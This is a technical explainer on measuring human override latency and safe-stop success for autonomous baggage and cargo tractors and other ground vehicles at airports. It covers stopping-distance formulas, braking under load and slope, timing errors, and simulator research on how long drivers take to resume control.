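# Human override and safe stops in autonomous vehicles: measuring latency and success rates, and setting thresholds near aircraft

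## How people take back or stop an autonomous vehicle, and where such vehicles work at airports

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a driver's input for some or all of a journey. Its automation can fail or encounter a situation its designers did not plan for, so a person needs a way to take control or stop the vehicle, and the vehicle needs a way to stop itself if nobody does. An override is any action a person takes to regain control from the automated system or stop the vehicle, whether or not the system requested it. Override latency is the time from the event that calls for the override to the moment the vehicle begins to respond. A safe stop, commanded or automatic, leaves the vehicle stationary in an acceptable place. A demand is any occasion, staged or real, that calls for an override or a safe stop, and the success rate is the share of demands in which the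 override or safe stop succeeds.

Much of the research on these measures concerns cars on public roads. Airports now face the same problem with slower vehicles that work around far more expensive aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems on Airports* lists the candidate vehicles as mowers, snow removal equipment, sweepers, security patrol vehicles, aircraft tugs, baggage carts and buses. *Advanced Ground Vehicle Technologies for Airside Operations* (Hubbard, Voyles and colleagues, 2020) assessed ten uses on the airside, the part of an airport where aircraft operate, and examined several in detail, including baggage carts.

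### Who has to respond when something fails

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The levels matter for measuring override times mainly because they define whether a person or the driving system must respond to a failure.

Up to Level 2, a driver must watch all the time and be ready to take over. The system may steer and brake together, but it can go wrong without warning, and the driver has to notice. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and traffic that its makers designed it for. The person may look away, but must resume driving after a takeover request, the system's signal that a human needs to take over. Takeover time is the interval from that request, or from the critical event if no request comes, to the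 person's first deliberate control input.

If a fault occurs or nobody answers a takeover request, a Level 4 system must itself carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should end in a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Level 5 removes the limits on where the vehicle can go, which hardly matters at an airport.

People at airports use the labels more loosely. Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省), in *空港制限区域内における搬送用車両の自動運転レベル４が実用化！*, defines Level 4 as the system performing every driving task under specific conditions with no driver on board, whereas SAE's definition depends on what happens after a failure. Japan Airlines' *国内初、東京（羽田・成田）2空港同時に「自動運転レベル4」実用化を開始* (2025) describes the airline's earlier running as equivalent to "Level 3", although a driver watched constantly and took evasive action when necessary. Under SAE's scheme, constant watching is a Level 2 duty. It is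 also the job of a safety driver, a trained person on board who supervises a system still on trial, whatever level it is intended to reach. The label can mislead anyone comparing takeover times, because a driver who is already watching the road can respond sooner than one who is not.

### Taking over the driving, or only stopping the vehicle

Control can return to a person in several ways, and they leave the vehicle in quite different hands.

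| Way | What the person does | What the vehicle does | Who drives next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or braking input | Turns the wheel or presses the pedal | Releases control | The person on board |
| Disengage button | Presses a switch at the driving position | Releases control | The person on board |
| Emergency stop on the vehicle | Presses a dedicated button | Halts at once | Nobody, until someone resets it |
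| Remote stop | Sends a stop command over a data link | Brakes to a halt | Nobody, until someone releases it |
| Remote instruction | Approves a move or chooses a path | Carries out the move under automation | The automated system |
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes from a desk, using video | Follows the remote controls | The remote operator |

When a driver can take over by steering or braking, designers have to choose how much force counts as deliberate. If the threshold is too low, a knee against the wheel can switch the automation off, and if it is too high, the driver has to struggle against the controls to take over. A disengage button avoids that ambiguity, but someone who presses it before taking hold of the wheel may leave a moving vehicle with no driver.

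An emergency stop requires much less of the person. Anyone within reach can press it, including a loader who has never driven the vehicle. In *トーイングトラクターに関する実装状況* (2026), a set of slides by Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways for a ministry committee, All Nippon Airways uses the term more broadly, to mean any halt, manual or automatic, that brings the vehicle to a safe state when people or equipment are in danger. Manual and automatic stops need to be counted separately because they fail for different reasons.

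The remote methods all depend on a data link and a remote operator, a person away from the vehicle who monitors it and can stop, instruct or drive it. Some methods depend on the link more than others. Remote driving needs a continuous picture from the vehicle and continuous commands to it, while a remote stop needs only one message to get through. A steering correction that arrives a second late may be useless, but the same delay does no harm to an instruction to a stationary tractor, such as "go round the parked truck on the left". Ground Handling International's *EZTow starts driverless trials at Kansai International Airport* reports a test of a remote-controlled vehicle there in April 2023 and a later trial of a fully automated tractor with no human operator on board.

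Stopping a vehicle is simpler than taking it over, and easier to test, but a stopped vehicle still has to be moved out of the way. Slides from Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways describe tractors at Tokyo's Haneda airport that stopped automatically because a fuel truck or a bus was blocking their route. Nearby ramp staff then drove the tractors manually. Because the tractors were already stationary, a takeover time from such an event would measure how long it takes someone to walk over, which has little in common with the takeover time of a driver in a moving car.

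The same slides show that a "driverless" operation still needs people. All Nippon Airways notes that automation creates work in remote monitoring and in coupling loads to the tractors. The two airlines are also considering sharing the staff who monitor vehicles remotely and the call-out staff who would hurry to a vehicle when something goes wrong.

### One baggage tractor, three stops

Suppose a tractor is pulling loaded baggage carts along an airport road at 15 km/h (about 4.2 metres per second), the top speed given for an automated tractor in AviationPros' *ANA Partners with Toyota Industries to Test Automated Technology at Saga Airport*. A tug begins to push an airliner backwards across the road ahead. The tractor's sensors miss the tail, which overhangs the road well above the ground. If the tractor is 25 metres from the aircraft's path, it will get there in six seconds. The human reaction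 and the braking must both fit within that time.

A safety driver aboard the tractor only has to see the aircraft's tail move and press the brake. The system has not issued a takeover request, so her takeover time runs from the start of the pushback. Override latency adds the machine's delay between the pedal press and the first braking. The tractor travels another 4.2 metres during each second of delay. Once it has stopped, she can drive it herself and reverse if it is too close to the aircraft.

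If a remote operator in a control room replaces the person in the tractor, video of the aircraft's moving tail has to reach his screen before he can react, and his stop command has to travel back. He may also have other vehicles to watch. Fixed cameras can help. Telematics Wire (2025) describes a system at Haneda that covers blind spots and relays video to vehicle operators and supervisors. If the operator presses the stop button and the tractor halts with its nose under the path of the tail, the override has succeeded because the tractor stopped on command, but the safe stop has failed because it stopped in the wrong place. If he has only a stop button, someone has to run out to the tractor or halt the pushback.

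In the last case, nobody responds. The data link drops just as the pushback starts. This is called lost link, a term that also covers a link that has become unacceptably slow. The control room normally sends the tractor a short signal at regular intervals. If the signal is missing for longer than a set limit, the tractor begins its minimal risk manoeuvre. Depending on its design, it might brake where it is or continue to a lay-by, though continuing could make matters worse here. Because no human reaction is involved, the timing depends only on the length of the limit and the time the tractor needs to stop.

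The tractor in this last case stops because it lost its link, not because of the aircraft. If the link were working and the operator looked at another screen for six seconds, nothing would trigger the brakes, because a vehicle's own safe stop covers only the faults and obstacles it can detect.

Within that limit, ordinary things can trigger a stop. On a planned seven-kilometre cargo route at Narita, east of Tokyo, All Nippon Airways expects that tractors may stop for weeds leaning into the lane, splashes from deep puddles, oncoming vehicles wider than their lane, and the loss of satellite positioning in a tunnel or behind buildings. The route also crosses the path of the airport's fire engines, where stopping would hardly be safe.

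A safe stop also depends on working brakes. According to *无人驾驶先在机场上班了* (孔, 2026), vehicles from the Chinese company UISEE at Urumqi check whether they slowed as intended after a braking command. If they did not, a second mechanism activates.

### The airport surface

An airport's apron consists of the stands, where aircraft park, and the space around them, where crews load, fuel and service the aircraft. Ground vehicles use service roads to travel between the stands, the cargo sheds and the baggage halls. These roads sometimes pass behind parked aircraft or cross taxiways, which connect the apron to the runways.

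"Movement area" has different meanings in American and international rules. In the FAA's *Emerging Entrants Bulletin 25-02, Testing and Demonstrating Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems (AGVS)* (2025), it means the runways, taxiways and other areas that aircraft use for taxiing, takeoff and landing, excluding loading aprons and parking areas. The FAA classes aprons as part of the non-movement area. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, includes aprons in the movement area and calls the runways and taxiways the manoeuvring area. A ban on driverless vehicles "in the movement area" would therefore apply to a tractor beside a parked aircraft under ICAO's definition but not under the FAA's. The terms "apron" and "manoeuvring area" avoid this confusion.

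### Where the human is, and where the vehicles work

The FAA's bulletin sorts autonomous ground vehicles into three configurations: those with a human monitor on board, those with nobody on board but a human able to monitor them remotely, and those with nobody on board but a human able to control them remotely. The safety driver in the tractor example belongs to the first configuration. The operator with only a stop button fits best under remote monitoring, because remote control would require a full set of driving controls.

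These configurations do not correspond to SAE's levels. A remotely monitored tractor with no one on board might be a Level 4 vehicle that can handle its own faults, or it might rely on its supervisor to catch every error over a radio link. The second kind is much more vulnerable to a lost link or a distracted operator.

By late 2026, vehicles with nobody on board were in regular service at several airports. Japan Airlines began driverless Level 4 towing on 15 December 2025 at Haneda, where its tractor carries cargo, and at Narita, where it carries baggage between the main building of Terminal 2 and the satellite. It added Fukuoka, its third airport, on 26 October 2026, according to Adams (2026) in *JAL introduces driverless cargo towing at Fukuoka Airport*. The cargo route there is about 1.7 kilometres long, according to Rockweew (2026) in *Japan Airlines expande tratores autônomos nível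 4 para aeroporto de Fukuoka*. All Nippon Airways has six tractors at Haneda that run 1.5 kilometres from a cargo shed to the stands. Hong Kong has used driverless cargo tractors since 2019 and has more than 50, according to 空警世界 (2026) in *香港机场无人车运营7年，50台4级自动驾驶牵引车行驶数百万公里*, a short post on the Chinese portal Sina. Urumqi has over 70 driverless vehicles for cargo, passengers, baggage and aircraft towing, according to 孔's newspaper account. At Zürich, two staff shuttles monitored by a control centre have run without a safety driver since the start of September 2026, in a trial due to last until the end of the year, according to *Flughafen Zürich testet automatisierte Crew-Shuttles ohne Fahrer an Bord*. Narita's operator is testing cargo tractors on the seven-kilometre road between its cargo areas and hopes for Level 4 service by March 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Narita Airport Shows Autonomous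 Cargo Towing Test* (2026). In the United States, the FAA still confines such vehicles to testing and demonstration outside the movement area.

Several of these routes keep well away from moving aircraft. Zürich's shuttles do not cross any taxiways. Japan's existing tractor routes have no direct connection with aircraft movements, according to 海事プレス社's *自動トーイングトラクター運用範囲拡大* (2026), and the transport ministry plans trials for late 2026 or early 2027 on service lanes where vehicles do meet aircraft. All Nippon Airways told the ministry's committee in August 2026 that its tractors cannot yet cross a taxiway or use the vehicle lane behind parked aircraft, because their onboard equipment is not enough by itself. Japan Airlines wants to go from four tractors to twenty at Narita by fiscal 2027. It expects further expansion to require the lane behind parked aircraft, which would also require cameras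 and information from air traffic control.

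## Calculation: from the first sign of danger to a standstill

Before a tractor can share a lane with moving aircraft, someone has to calculate how far it will travel after something goes wrong. That distance depends on its speed, its brakes and the delay before the brakes take hold. The delay is the hardest of the three to determine, because a tester could start or stop the clock at many points during a single stop.

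### The stages of a stop

The table gives illustrative times for each stage when a remote operator stops a tractor travelling at 25 km/h without trailers. Each stage starts when the one above it ends, so a single record marks both moments.

| Stage | Ends when | What records it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard appears | An aircraft's tail starts to move | Fixed camera | 0.00 s |
| Noticing | The operator's eyes settle on the tail | Eye tracker | 1.10 s |
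| Deciding | His hand starts to move | Camera at the desk | 1.70 s |
| Moving the control | The stop button makes contact | Switch signal in the desk's log | 1.95 s |
| Sending | The command reaches the vehicle | Arrival time in the vehicle's communications log | 2.10 s |
| Accepting | The computer requests braking | Brake request on the vehicle's internal network | 2.18 s |
| First braking | The tractor begins to slow | Accelerometer | 2.45 s |
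| Building brake force | Braking reaches full strength | Brake-pressure sensor, accelerometer | 2.99 s |
| Stopping | The tractor stands still | Wheel-speed sensor, fixed camera | 5.50 s |

With a safety driver on board, there is no sending stage, and a pedal sensor replaces the button. When the vehicle stops for an obstacle by itself, the first detection in its perception log replaces the operator's glance. If the link is lost, a timer replaces all the human stages. If the timer runs for one second, the tractor covers 6.9 metres before its computer sends a braking request.

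Some of these boundaries are hard to place exactly. An eye tracker records where the operator looked, but people can look straight at something without noticing it. No instrument records a decision, so testers have to use the first movement of the hand instead. The start is also debatable, since a pushback arguably begins when the tug's beacon comes on, when the tail moves, or when the tail enters the camera's view, and those moments may be seconds apart.

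In a staged test, the testers can choose the starting point in advance. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) describes a way to do this for driverless industrial vehicles. A tester pushes a cylinder the size of a human lower leg into the vehicle's path. As the cylinder enters, it breaks a light beam, which switches on a lamp in view of an overhead camera. A second beam and lamp mark the vehicle's arrival in the test area, and a grid on the floor shows how far the vehicle travels before it stops. One reason to film from outside the vehicle is that its buyers may not have access to its internal logs.

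### One stop, several latencies

The tractor in the table stops once, yet an honest tester could report any of these times for it.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Button makes contact | Command reaches the vehicle | 0.15 s |
| Button makes contact | Tractor begins to slow | 0.50 s |
| Hazard appears | Button makes contact | 1.95 s |
| Hazard appears | Tractor begins to slow | 2.45 s |
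| Hazard appears | Tractor stands still | 5.50 s |

The full override latency is 2.45 seconds. A supplier who advertises "half a second" may be accurately reporting the machine's delay but omitting the other four-fifths of the total.

Brake engineers deliberately exclude the driver's reaction time when they measure stopping distance. ISO's *Powered industrial trucks and tractors* (2010), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, measures the distance from the instant the driver begins to move the brake control. It also defines a brake reaction time, which starts at the same instant. To find where it ends, testers plot speed against time and draw one straight line through the steady speed before braking and another through the steady fall in speed during full braking. The brake reaction time ends where the lines cross. ISO found that this time varied widely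 among trucks tested in the United States, Japan and Germany, and adopted 0.54 seconds for its calculations, a value that a European directive already used for lorries.

The crossing point lets us treat the gradual build-up of braking as a simple delay. In the example, the brakes start to act at 2.45 seconds and reach full strength at 2.99 seconds. The tractor stops almost exactly where it would have if it had kept its full speed until 2.72 seconds, halfway through the build-up, and then braked fully at once. The brake reaction time, measured from the computer's brake request to that halfway point, is 0.54 seconds.

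A test report should therefore give at least three figures, each with its start and end events: the human time (1.95 seconds here), the time from command to deceleration (0.50 seconds) and the total time to standstill (5.50 seconds). Anyone trying to shorten the stop needs separate figures because a better screen layout, for example, might reduce the human time without making slow brakes any faster. The total also has to be measured over whole stops. The slowest results for each stage may come from different stops, since the operator who was slowest to notice may have been the quickest to press, so adding them up may give a total that no actual stop took.

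The machine's share of the delay should be tested separately. Gopiao (2023), in *Characterizing and Comparing the ADS Maneuver Execution Subsystem Performance of Two Vehicles*, fed a predetermined path and speed directly into two automated vehicles on a test track, so their perception and planning software did not influence the result. One of the two consistently lagged when it applied the brakes, so a delay measured on one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

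### The stopping distance

The distance a vehicle needs is

**d = v·t + v²/(2a)**

where

- *d* is the distance travelled from the start event to standstill, in metres
- *v* is the speed at the start event, in metres per second
- *t* is the latency, in seconds, during which the vehicle keeps its speed
- *a* is the deceleration, in metres per second squared (m/s²), which the formula treats as constant

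The term *v·t* is the distance covered before braking. Once the brakes act, the vehicle takes *v/a* seconds to stop and averages half its original speed, so it travels another *v²/(2a)*. Strictly, *t* should include half of the brake build-up time, as the 2.72 seconds in the example does. Using the 2.45 seconds of override latency instead would make the calculated distance 1.9 metres too short.

At 25 km/h, *v* is 6.94 m/s. If *a* is 2.5 m/s², braking takes 9.6 metres whatever the latency. A latency of 2.72 seconds adds 18.9 metres, for a total of about 28.5 metres. With a latency of 0.5 seconds, the total is about 13.1 metres. A planner who mistook the supplier's half second for the whole latency would expect the tractor to stop in less than half the distance it needs.

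Stopping distance rises faster than speed, because the distance travelled during the latency is proportional to speed and the braking distance is proportional to speed squared. Driving at 15 km/h instead of 25, with the same 2.72 seconds of latency and the same brakes, cuts the stopping distance from 28.5 metres to 14.8.

The deceleration of 2.5 m/s² is an assumption. ISO's *Powered industrial trucks and tractors* (1996), a superseded brake standard, required at least 2.45 m/s², or 25% of the acceleration of gravity, for most industrial trucks rated at up to 16 tonnes and able to exceed 13.4 km/h. A tractor without trailers should decelerate faster than that, but one pulling a full train of dollies, the low trailers that carry baggage and cargo, may decelerate much more slowly.

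### The longest latency a clear distance allows

Planners often know the distance and want the time. If *D* is the clear distance ahead, in metres, the longest tolerable latency is

**t = (D − v²/(2a)) / v**

For a vehicle travelling at 25 km/h and braking at 2.5 m/s², a clear distance of 25 metres leaves 2.2 seconds for everything that happens before the brakes take hold. Fifteen metres leave 0.77 seconds. For 9 metres the result is negative, so no override can prevent the collision unless the vehicle is already going more slowly when the hazard appears.

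The same formula can give that lower speed:

**v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − a·t**

With a latency of 2.72 seconds, a braking rate of 2.5 m/s² and 25 metres of clear road, the highest safe speed is about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

In the earlier pushback example, with the tractor at 15 km/h and 25 metres away, braking at 2.5 m/s² leaves 5.2 of the six seconds for noticing, deciding and sending the command. If the loaded train slows at 0.77 m/s² instead, that time falls to 3.3 seconds.

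### How load, slope and surface change the braking

The 0.77 m/s² comes from the manufacturer Jiangsu Tianyi Airport Special Equipment, whose *Baggage and Cargo Tractors Braking Performance Introduction* gives stopping distances for an electric tractor with a gross mass of 3,750 kg. Without a trailer, the tractor stops in 4 metres from 19.3 km/h, though the trade website AeroExpo gives 3.8 metres for the same model. Towing its rated 35,500 kg, it needs 5 metres to stop from only 10 km/h.

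Aircraft tugs show the same pattern. *Service brakes*, part of a US Air Force specification for aircraft tow tractors, sets maximum stopping distances with and without a towed load. In *Towbarless Towing Vehicle Operations*, a study for the FAA, Hayhoe and Patterson (2009) simulated a tractor towing a much larger aircraft, an empty Boeing 777. The decelerations below are *v²/(2d)*, using each source's speed and distance.

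| Vehicle and load | Speed | Distance | Deceleration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage tractor alone | 19.3 km/h | 4.0 m | 3.6 m/s² | Jiangsu Tianyi Airport Special Equipment, manufacturer's figure |
| Same, towing 11,340 kg | 10 km/h | 4.0 m | 0.96 m/s² | As above |
| Same, towing 35,500 kg | 10 km/h | 5.0 m | 0.77 m/s² | As above |
| Aircraft tractor alone | 24 km/h | 3.0 m | 7.4 m/s² | USAF, requirement |
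| Same, towing 79 tonnes | 8 km/h | 5.5 m | 0.46 m/s² | As above |
| Same, down a 3% slope | 8 km/h | 10.1 m | 0.25 m/s² | As above |
| Tractor towing a 186-tonne Boeing 777 | 32 km/h | 64.8 m | 0.62 m/s² | Hayhoe and Patterson, simulation |

None of these rows is a documented track measurement, and in several it is unclear which event starts the measurement. At 24 km/h, a tractor travels 3.6 metres during ISO's 0.54-second brake reaction time, which is more than the Air Force allows for the entire stop. The Air Force limit must therefore either count distance only once the brakes grip or assume brakes that react much faster. The same doubt applies to the baggage tractor's 4 metres.

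The deceleration given for the full baggage train, 0.77 m/s², may be too high. Slowing 39 tonnes at that rate takes a force of about 30 kilonewtons, or 82% of the tractor's own weight. That is about as much as rubber tyres can deliver on dry concrete, and more than twice the force that slows the tractor at 3.6 m/s² when it runs alone. The dollies' brakes or rolling resistance would have to supply some of the force. If the dollies had no brakes and the tractor braked with no more force than it does alone, the train would slow at about 0.34 m/s² and need 11 metres to stop from 10 km/h.

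Even the manufacturer's figure changes the earlier result. If the full train could reach 25 km/h and still slow at 0.77 m/s², braking alone would take 31 metres. That is more than the 25 metres of clear road, so the tolerable latency would be negative.

Standard brake tests don't show this, because the tractor pulls nothing. The 1996 ISO edition required tractors without trailers to brake at 35% or 50% of gravity on a dry, level surface, depending on how many wheels had brakes. China's current standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Powered industrial trucks* (2023), is identical to the latest ISO edition, *Powered industrial trucks and tractors* (2020), and still requires tractors to be tested unladen or without a trailer. The 2020 ISO edition also excludes braking after someone presses an emergency switch or the control system shuts down. A remote stop or a lost-link stop may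 use that kind of braking, so testers need to measure its deceleration separately from the pedal's.

They also need to choose a load. The European Committee for Standardization's *Aircraft ground support equipment* (2025) requires the maker of a baggage tractor to agree with the user on a "maximum-braked train mass". Tests at that mass would give an airport a value of *a* for its heaviest permitted train.

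Gravity reduces a vehicle's deceleration on a descent and increases it on a climb. A 3% descent reduces it by about 0.29 m/s², which makes little difference to a bare tractor braking at 2.5 m/s². For the full train, the loss is more than a third of the deceleration, and the braking distance from 25 km/h grows from 31 metres to about 50. NSW DPI, the department responsible for mine safety in New South Wales, uses a brake-test formula for mine vehicles that corrects for both the slope of the test road and the vehicle's actual mass. In track tests, Gopiao tried low tyre pressure, bumps and gradients, and only the gradient significantly affected both vehicles.

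Water, snow and ice reduce the braking force that tyres can exert on the ground. With every wheel braked on a level road, the deceleration *a* cannot exceed *μg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient between tyre and surface and *g* is 9.81 m/s². If *μ* falls to 0.1, a plausible value for ice, the limit is about 1 m/s² and a tractor needs almost 25 metres to stop from 25 km/h. Towing unbraked dollies lengthens this distance, because they add mass but no braking force.

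Airports already measure deceleration on runways by braking a vehicle and reading an instrument inside it. BMT Fleet Technology's *Effect of Vehicle Parameters on the Friction Coefficients Measured by Decelerometers* describes 76 trials with five vehicles on winter surfaces, run to see how vehicle type, weight distribution and antilock brakes affected the readings. An airport could take similar readings on its service roads, ideally with the tractor and dollies that will use them.

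### Why the brakes should not simply grip harder

Stronger braking shortens the braking distance, *v²/(2a)*, but it is not always safer. In its 2010 report, ISO concluded from truck tests that too high a deceleration would not improve safety, because loads shift or fall off and the truck can become unstable. Some of the trucks had settings that limited their braking for this reason. A suitcase that slides off a dolly during an emergency stop becomes debris near aircraft engines.

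Standing passengers on an apron bus face a similar problem. Their feet slow with the floor while their upper bodies keep moving, and if braking starts suddenly they have no time to brace. If an operator limits braking to 1.5 m/s² to protect them, the braking distance from 25 km/h rises from 9.6 to 16.1 metres. The extra 6.4 metres is the distance the bus would cover during 0.9 seconds of latency, so a bus needs either a quicker override or a lower speed than a tractor with the same clear distance.

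When a tractor towing an aircraft brakes, it puts force on the aircraft's nose gear. In Hayhoe and Patterson's simulation, applying full tractor braking instantly put a peak force of 207 kilonewtons on the Boeing 777's nose gear. Building up the braking over one second cut the peak to about 110 kilonewtons and lengthened the stop by only about 4 metres, from 64.8 to 68.9, which looks worthwhile for most purposes.

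The simulation followed an incident at Dallas/Fort Worth in April 2008. A driver was towing an empty 777 with nobody in the cockpit and braked for the line before an active runway, but the tractor began to buck, and both tractor and aircraft crossed the line. With the aircraft's own brakes, whose force also built up over one second, the simulated stop took 12.5 metres. But Boeing advises against using them during such towing because, with some combinations of tractor and aircraft, they could damage or collapse the nose gear.

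### Clocks that disagree

The stage times in the first table come from at least three clocks, one each in the control room, the vehicle and the external camera. If the control-room clock runs 0.1 seconds ahead of the vehicle's, the command will appear to take 0.05 seconds to reach the vehicle instead of 0.15. If it runs 0.2 seconds ahead, the command will appear to arrive before it was sent. Clocks also drift, and one that gains 20 parts per million will be 1.7 seconds fast after a day.

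Testers usually synchronize all the clocks to a common reference, such as satellite time or a network time server, and compare them before and after each run. The second comparison matters because a vehicle can lose the satellite signal behind a building. Testers can also avoid comparing clocks by having the vehicle return an acknowledgement and timing the round trip on the control room's clock. Halving the result gives the one-way delay only if both directions are equally fast, which they often aren't.

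A lamp works better than a timestamp for marking the stop command on video. Testers can wire the lamp to the stop button and place it in view of the camera that films the tractor. The recording then shows the command and the braking on one clock, much as in the ASTM method.

Sampling adds error even when the clocks are perfect. A log that records ten times a second can register an event up to 0.1 seconds late. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes a frame every 0.033 seconds, and a tractor at 25 km/h moves 23 centimetres in that time. The frame rate may also be off, so ASTM has testers film a running timer for at least ten seconds and accepts an average rate within 5% of the nominal one. An error of 5% over 2.72 seconds is 0.14 seconds, or nearly a metre of travel at that speed.

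The moment when the tractor "begins to slow" also depends on a threshold, because an accelerometer picks up vibration from the road. If testers wait until deceleration reaches 0.5 m/s², they will mark the start of braking in the example about 0.11 seconds late. Smoothing the signal can add to this delay. If a report omits the threshold, its latencies are hard to compare with those in other reports.

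These errors matter most for the short stages. A clock offset of 0.02 seconds, one camera frame and one slow log entry could together make an interval wrong by 0.15 seconds. That is under 3% of the total time to standstill, but it is as long as the command takes to reach the vehicle. When checking whether the tractor stops in time, it is safer to add the possible error to the latency before using the formula. At 25 km/h, the tractor uses up about one metre of clear distance in 0.15 seconds.

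## Experiments with drivers inside the vehicle

A clock error of 0.15 seconds is small compared with the differences in how quickly drivers respond. Some take back control in under a second, while others need several seconds or never respond. Most of the evidence on these differences comes from ordinary drivers in car simulators, where conditions are very different from those on an airport apron.

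### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator and does some other task while the automation drives. The system issues a takeover request a fixed time before the car reaches a hazard or the system gives up control. This interval is called the time budget. The simulator records when the driver first moves the wheel or pedals.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 drivers in a simulated car at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the driver watched a moving blue box and pressed a button whenever its position matched an earlier one. After 30 to 60 seconds, when the car was seven seconds from a collision scene, three beeps sounded and a message appeared on the windscreen. The driver then had to take over, steer round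 the obstruction and return to the lane. Each driver did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and harder or easier versions of the box task. No driver crashed.

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies. A blocked or narrowed lane was the most common emergency, and a game was the most common distraction.

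### When manual driving starts

ISO 21959, a technical report on human performance in automated driving, ends the takeover time at the "start of manual driving". *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret this phrase in two ways. Some end the measurement when the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands back on the wheel. Others end it at the first deliberate steering or braking input. The two moments can be far apart if a driver grips the wheel and then looks around before deciding what to do.

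Liang and colleagues chose the deliberate input, partly because earlier experiments had found that the time people need to position their hands and feet hardly changes between scenarios. Researchers commonly count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel.

These thresholds are conventions that not every study follows. Soares and colleagues found one study that counted braking from 2% of maximum brake pressure. A driver who presses the pedal gradually reaches 2% before 10%, so the same foot movement can produce two different takeover times. A stop button is easier to time because its switch closes at a definite moment.

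Even a deliberate input doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener distinguish "sufficient" control, when a person is physically able to drive, from "full" control, when the person also understands the situation. Most experiments measure only how long drivers take to reach sufficient control.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

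The largest synthesis of these experiments, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each value summarizes a group, so individual drivers' times must have varied more.

To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The last column below converts each effect from time into the distance a tractor covers at 25 km/h.

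| Change in conditions | Change in mean takeover time | Distance at 25 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget (lower urgency) | +1.35 s | +9.4 m |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +9.2 m |
| Visual task with hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s | +2.0 m |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | −6.9 m |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | −4.0 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s | +8.3 m |
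| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s | +3.4 m |
| Driver could anticipate the request* | −0.54 s | −3.8 m |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual-only request* | −1.41 s | −9.8 m |

*Five or fewer studies.

The handheld device matters so much because the driver has to put it down and move both arms before steering. An airport can immediately address this by keeping phones and tablets out of a safety driver's hands. Whether an alert uses sound or vibration appears to matter much less than avoiding a purely visual alert, which a driver looking elsewhere can miss.

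Drivers given a longer time budget take over later because they use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, not because they are less capable. Zhang and colleagues explain this with an older distinction between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. They cite an experiment in which participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, and another in which participants given a 60-second countdown were in no hurry and took over after 19.8 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton likewise found in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers under no time pressure took longer than the published literature suggested.

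Only the results for urgent takeovers are relevant to an emergency stop. In a statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, the mean takeover time is 2.15 seconds at high urgency, 2.75 at medium urgency and 3.43 at low urgency, assuming an audible request and a driver occupied with a hands-free visual task. Age had no clear effect in the model.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, a more recent analysis of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, contradicts some of these findings. Takeover times were 64.7% shorter with an alert and 14.8% shorter with a head-up display. They were 1.8% longer for each extra second of time budget and 14.2% longer for each additional lane. Each step up in traffic volume shortened them by 10.8%, and urgent requests lengthened them by 36.7%.

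Sekadakis and Yannis found effects of traffic and urgency opposite to those found by Zhang and colleagues, and plausibly suggest that drivers pay more attention in heavy traffic. On both points, however, comparisons within single experiments seem a better guide than their meta-regression, which compares experiments that may differ in many respects at once. Urgent scenarios, for example, often demand a harder decision as well. When experimenters changed only the traffic, drivers usually took longer to respond in heavier traffic. In one experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

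### Slow drivers and drivers who never respond

The average takeover time may be a poor guide to whether a tractor will hit an aircraft, because that depends on how fast its own driver reacts that day. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers near the fast end and a few taking far longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.123 times the median in 14 studies that reported both.

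That ratio allows a rough estimate of how slow the slowest drivers are. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape, then

**mean / median = exp(σ²/2)**

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the takeover time. A ratio of 1.123 gives a *σ* of about 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.42 seconds, the slowest 5% of drivers take more than 5.3 seconds and the slowest 1% more than 7.4. About one driver in 70 would still not have touched the controls when a seven-second budget ran out.

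At 25 km/h, a driver at the 95th percentile of response time travels 18 metres further before responding than a driver with the mean response time. These percentiles are only illustrative, because the 2.72-second figure combines many different conditions, but any distribution with a similar skew would produce a gap of this kind.

Experimenters usually leave drivers who never respond out of the mean takeover time, because those drivers have no time to include. If 19 of 20 drivers respond after 2.5 seconds and the last never responds, the reported mean is 2.5 seconds, although one override in 20 failed. A test report therefore needs to give the number of non-responses next to the times.

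Any safety margin added to the mean response time has to grow with the mean. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean and the standard deviation, so conditions that slow the average driver also make response times vary more between drivers. Wintersberger and colleagues argue that the maximum or a chosen percentile may be more useful for safety than the mean, although estimating a high percentile with confidence takes many more trials.

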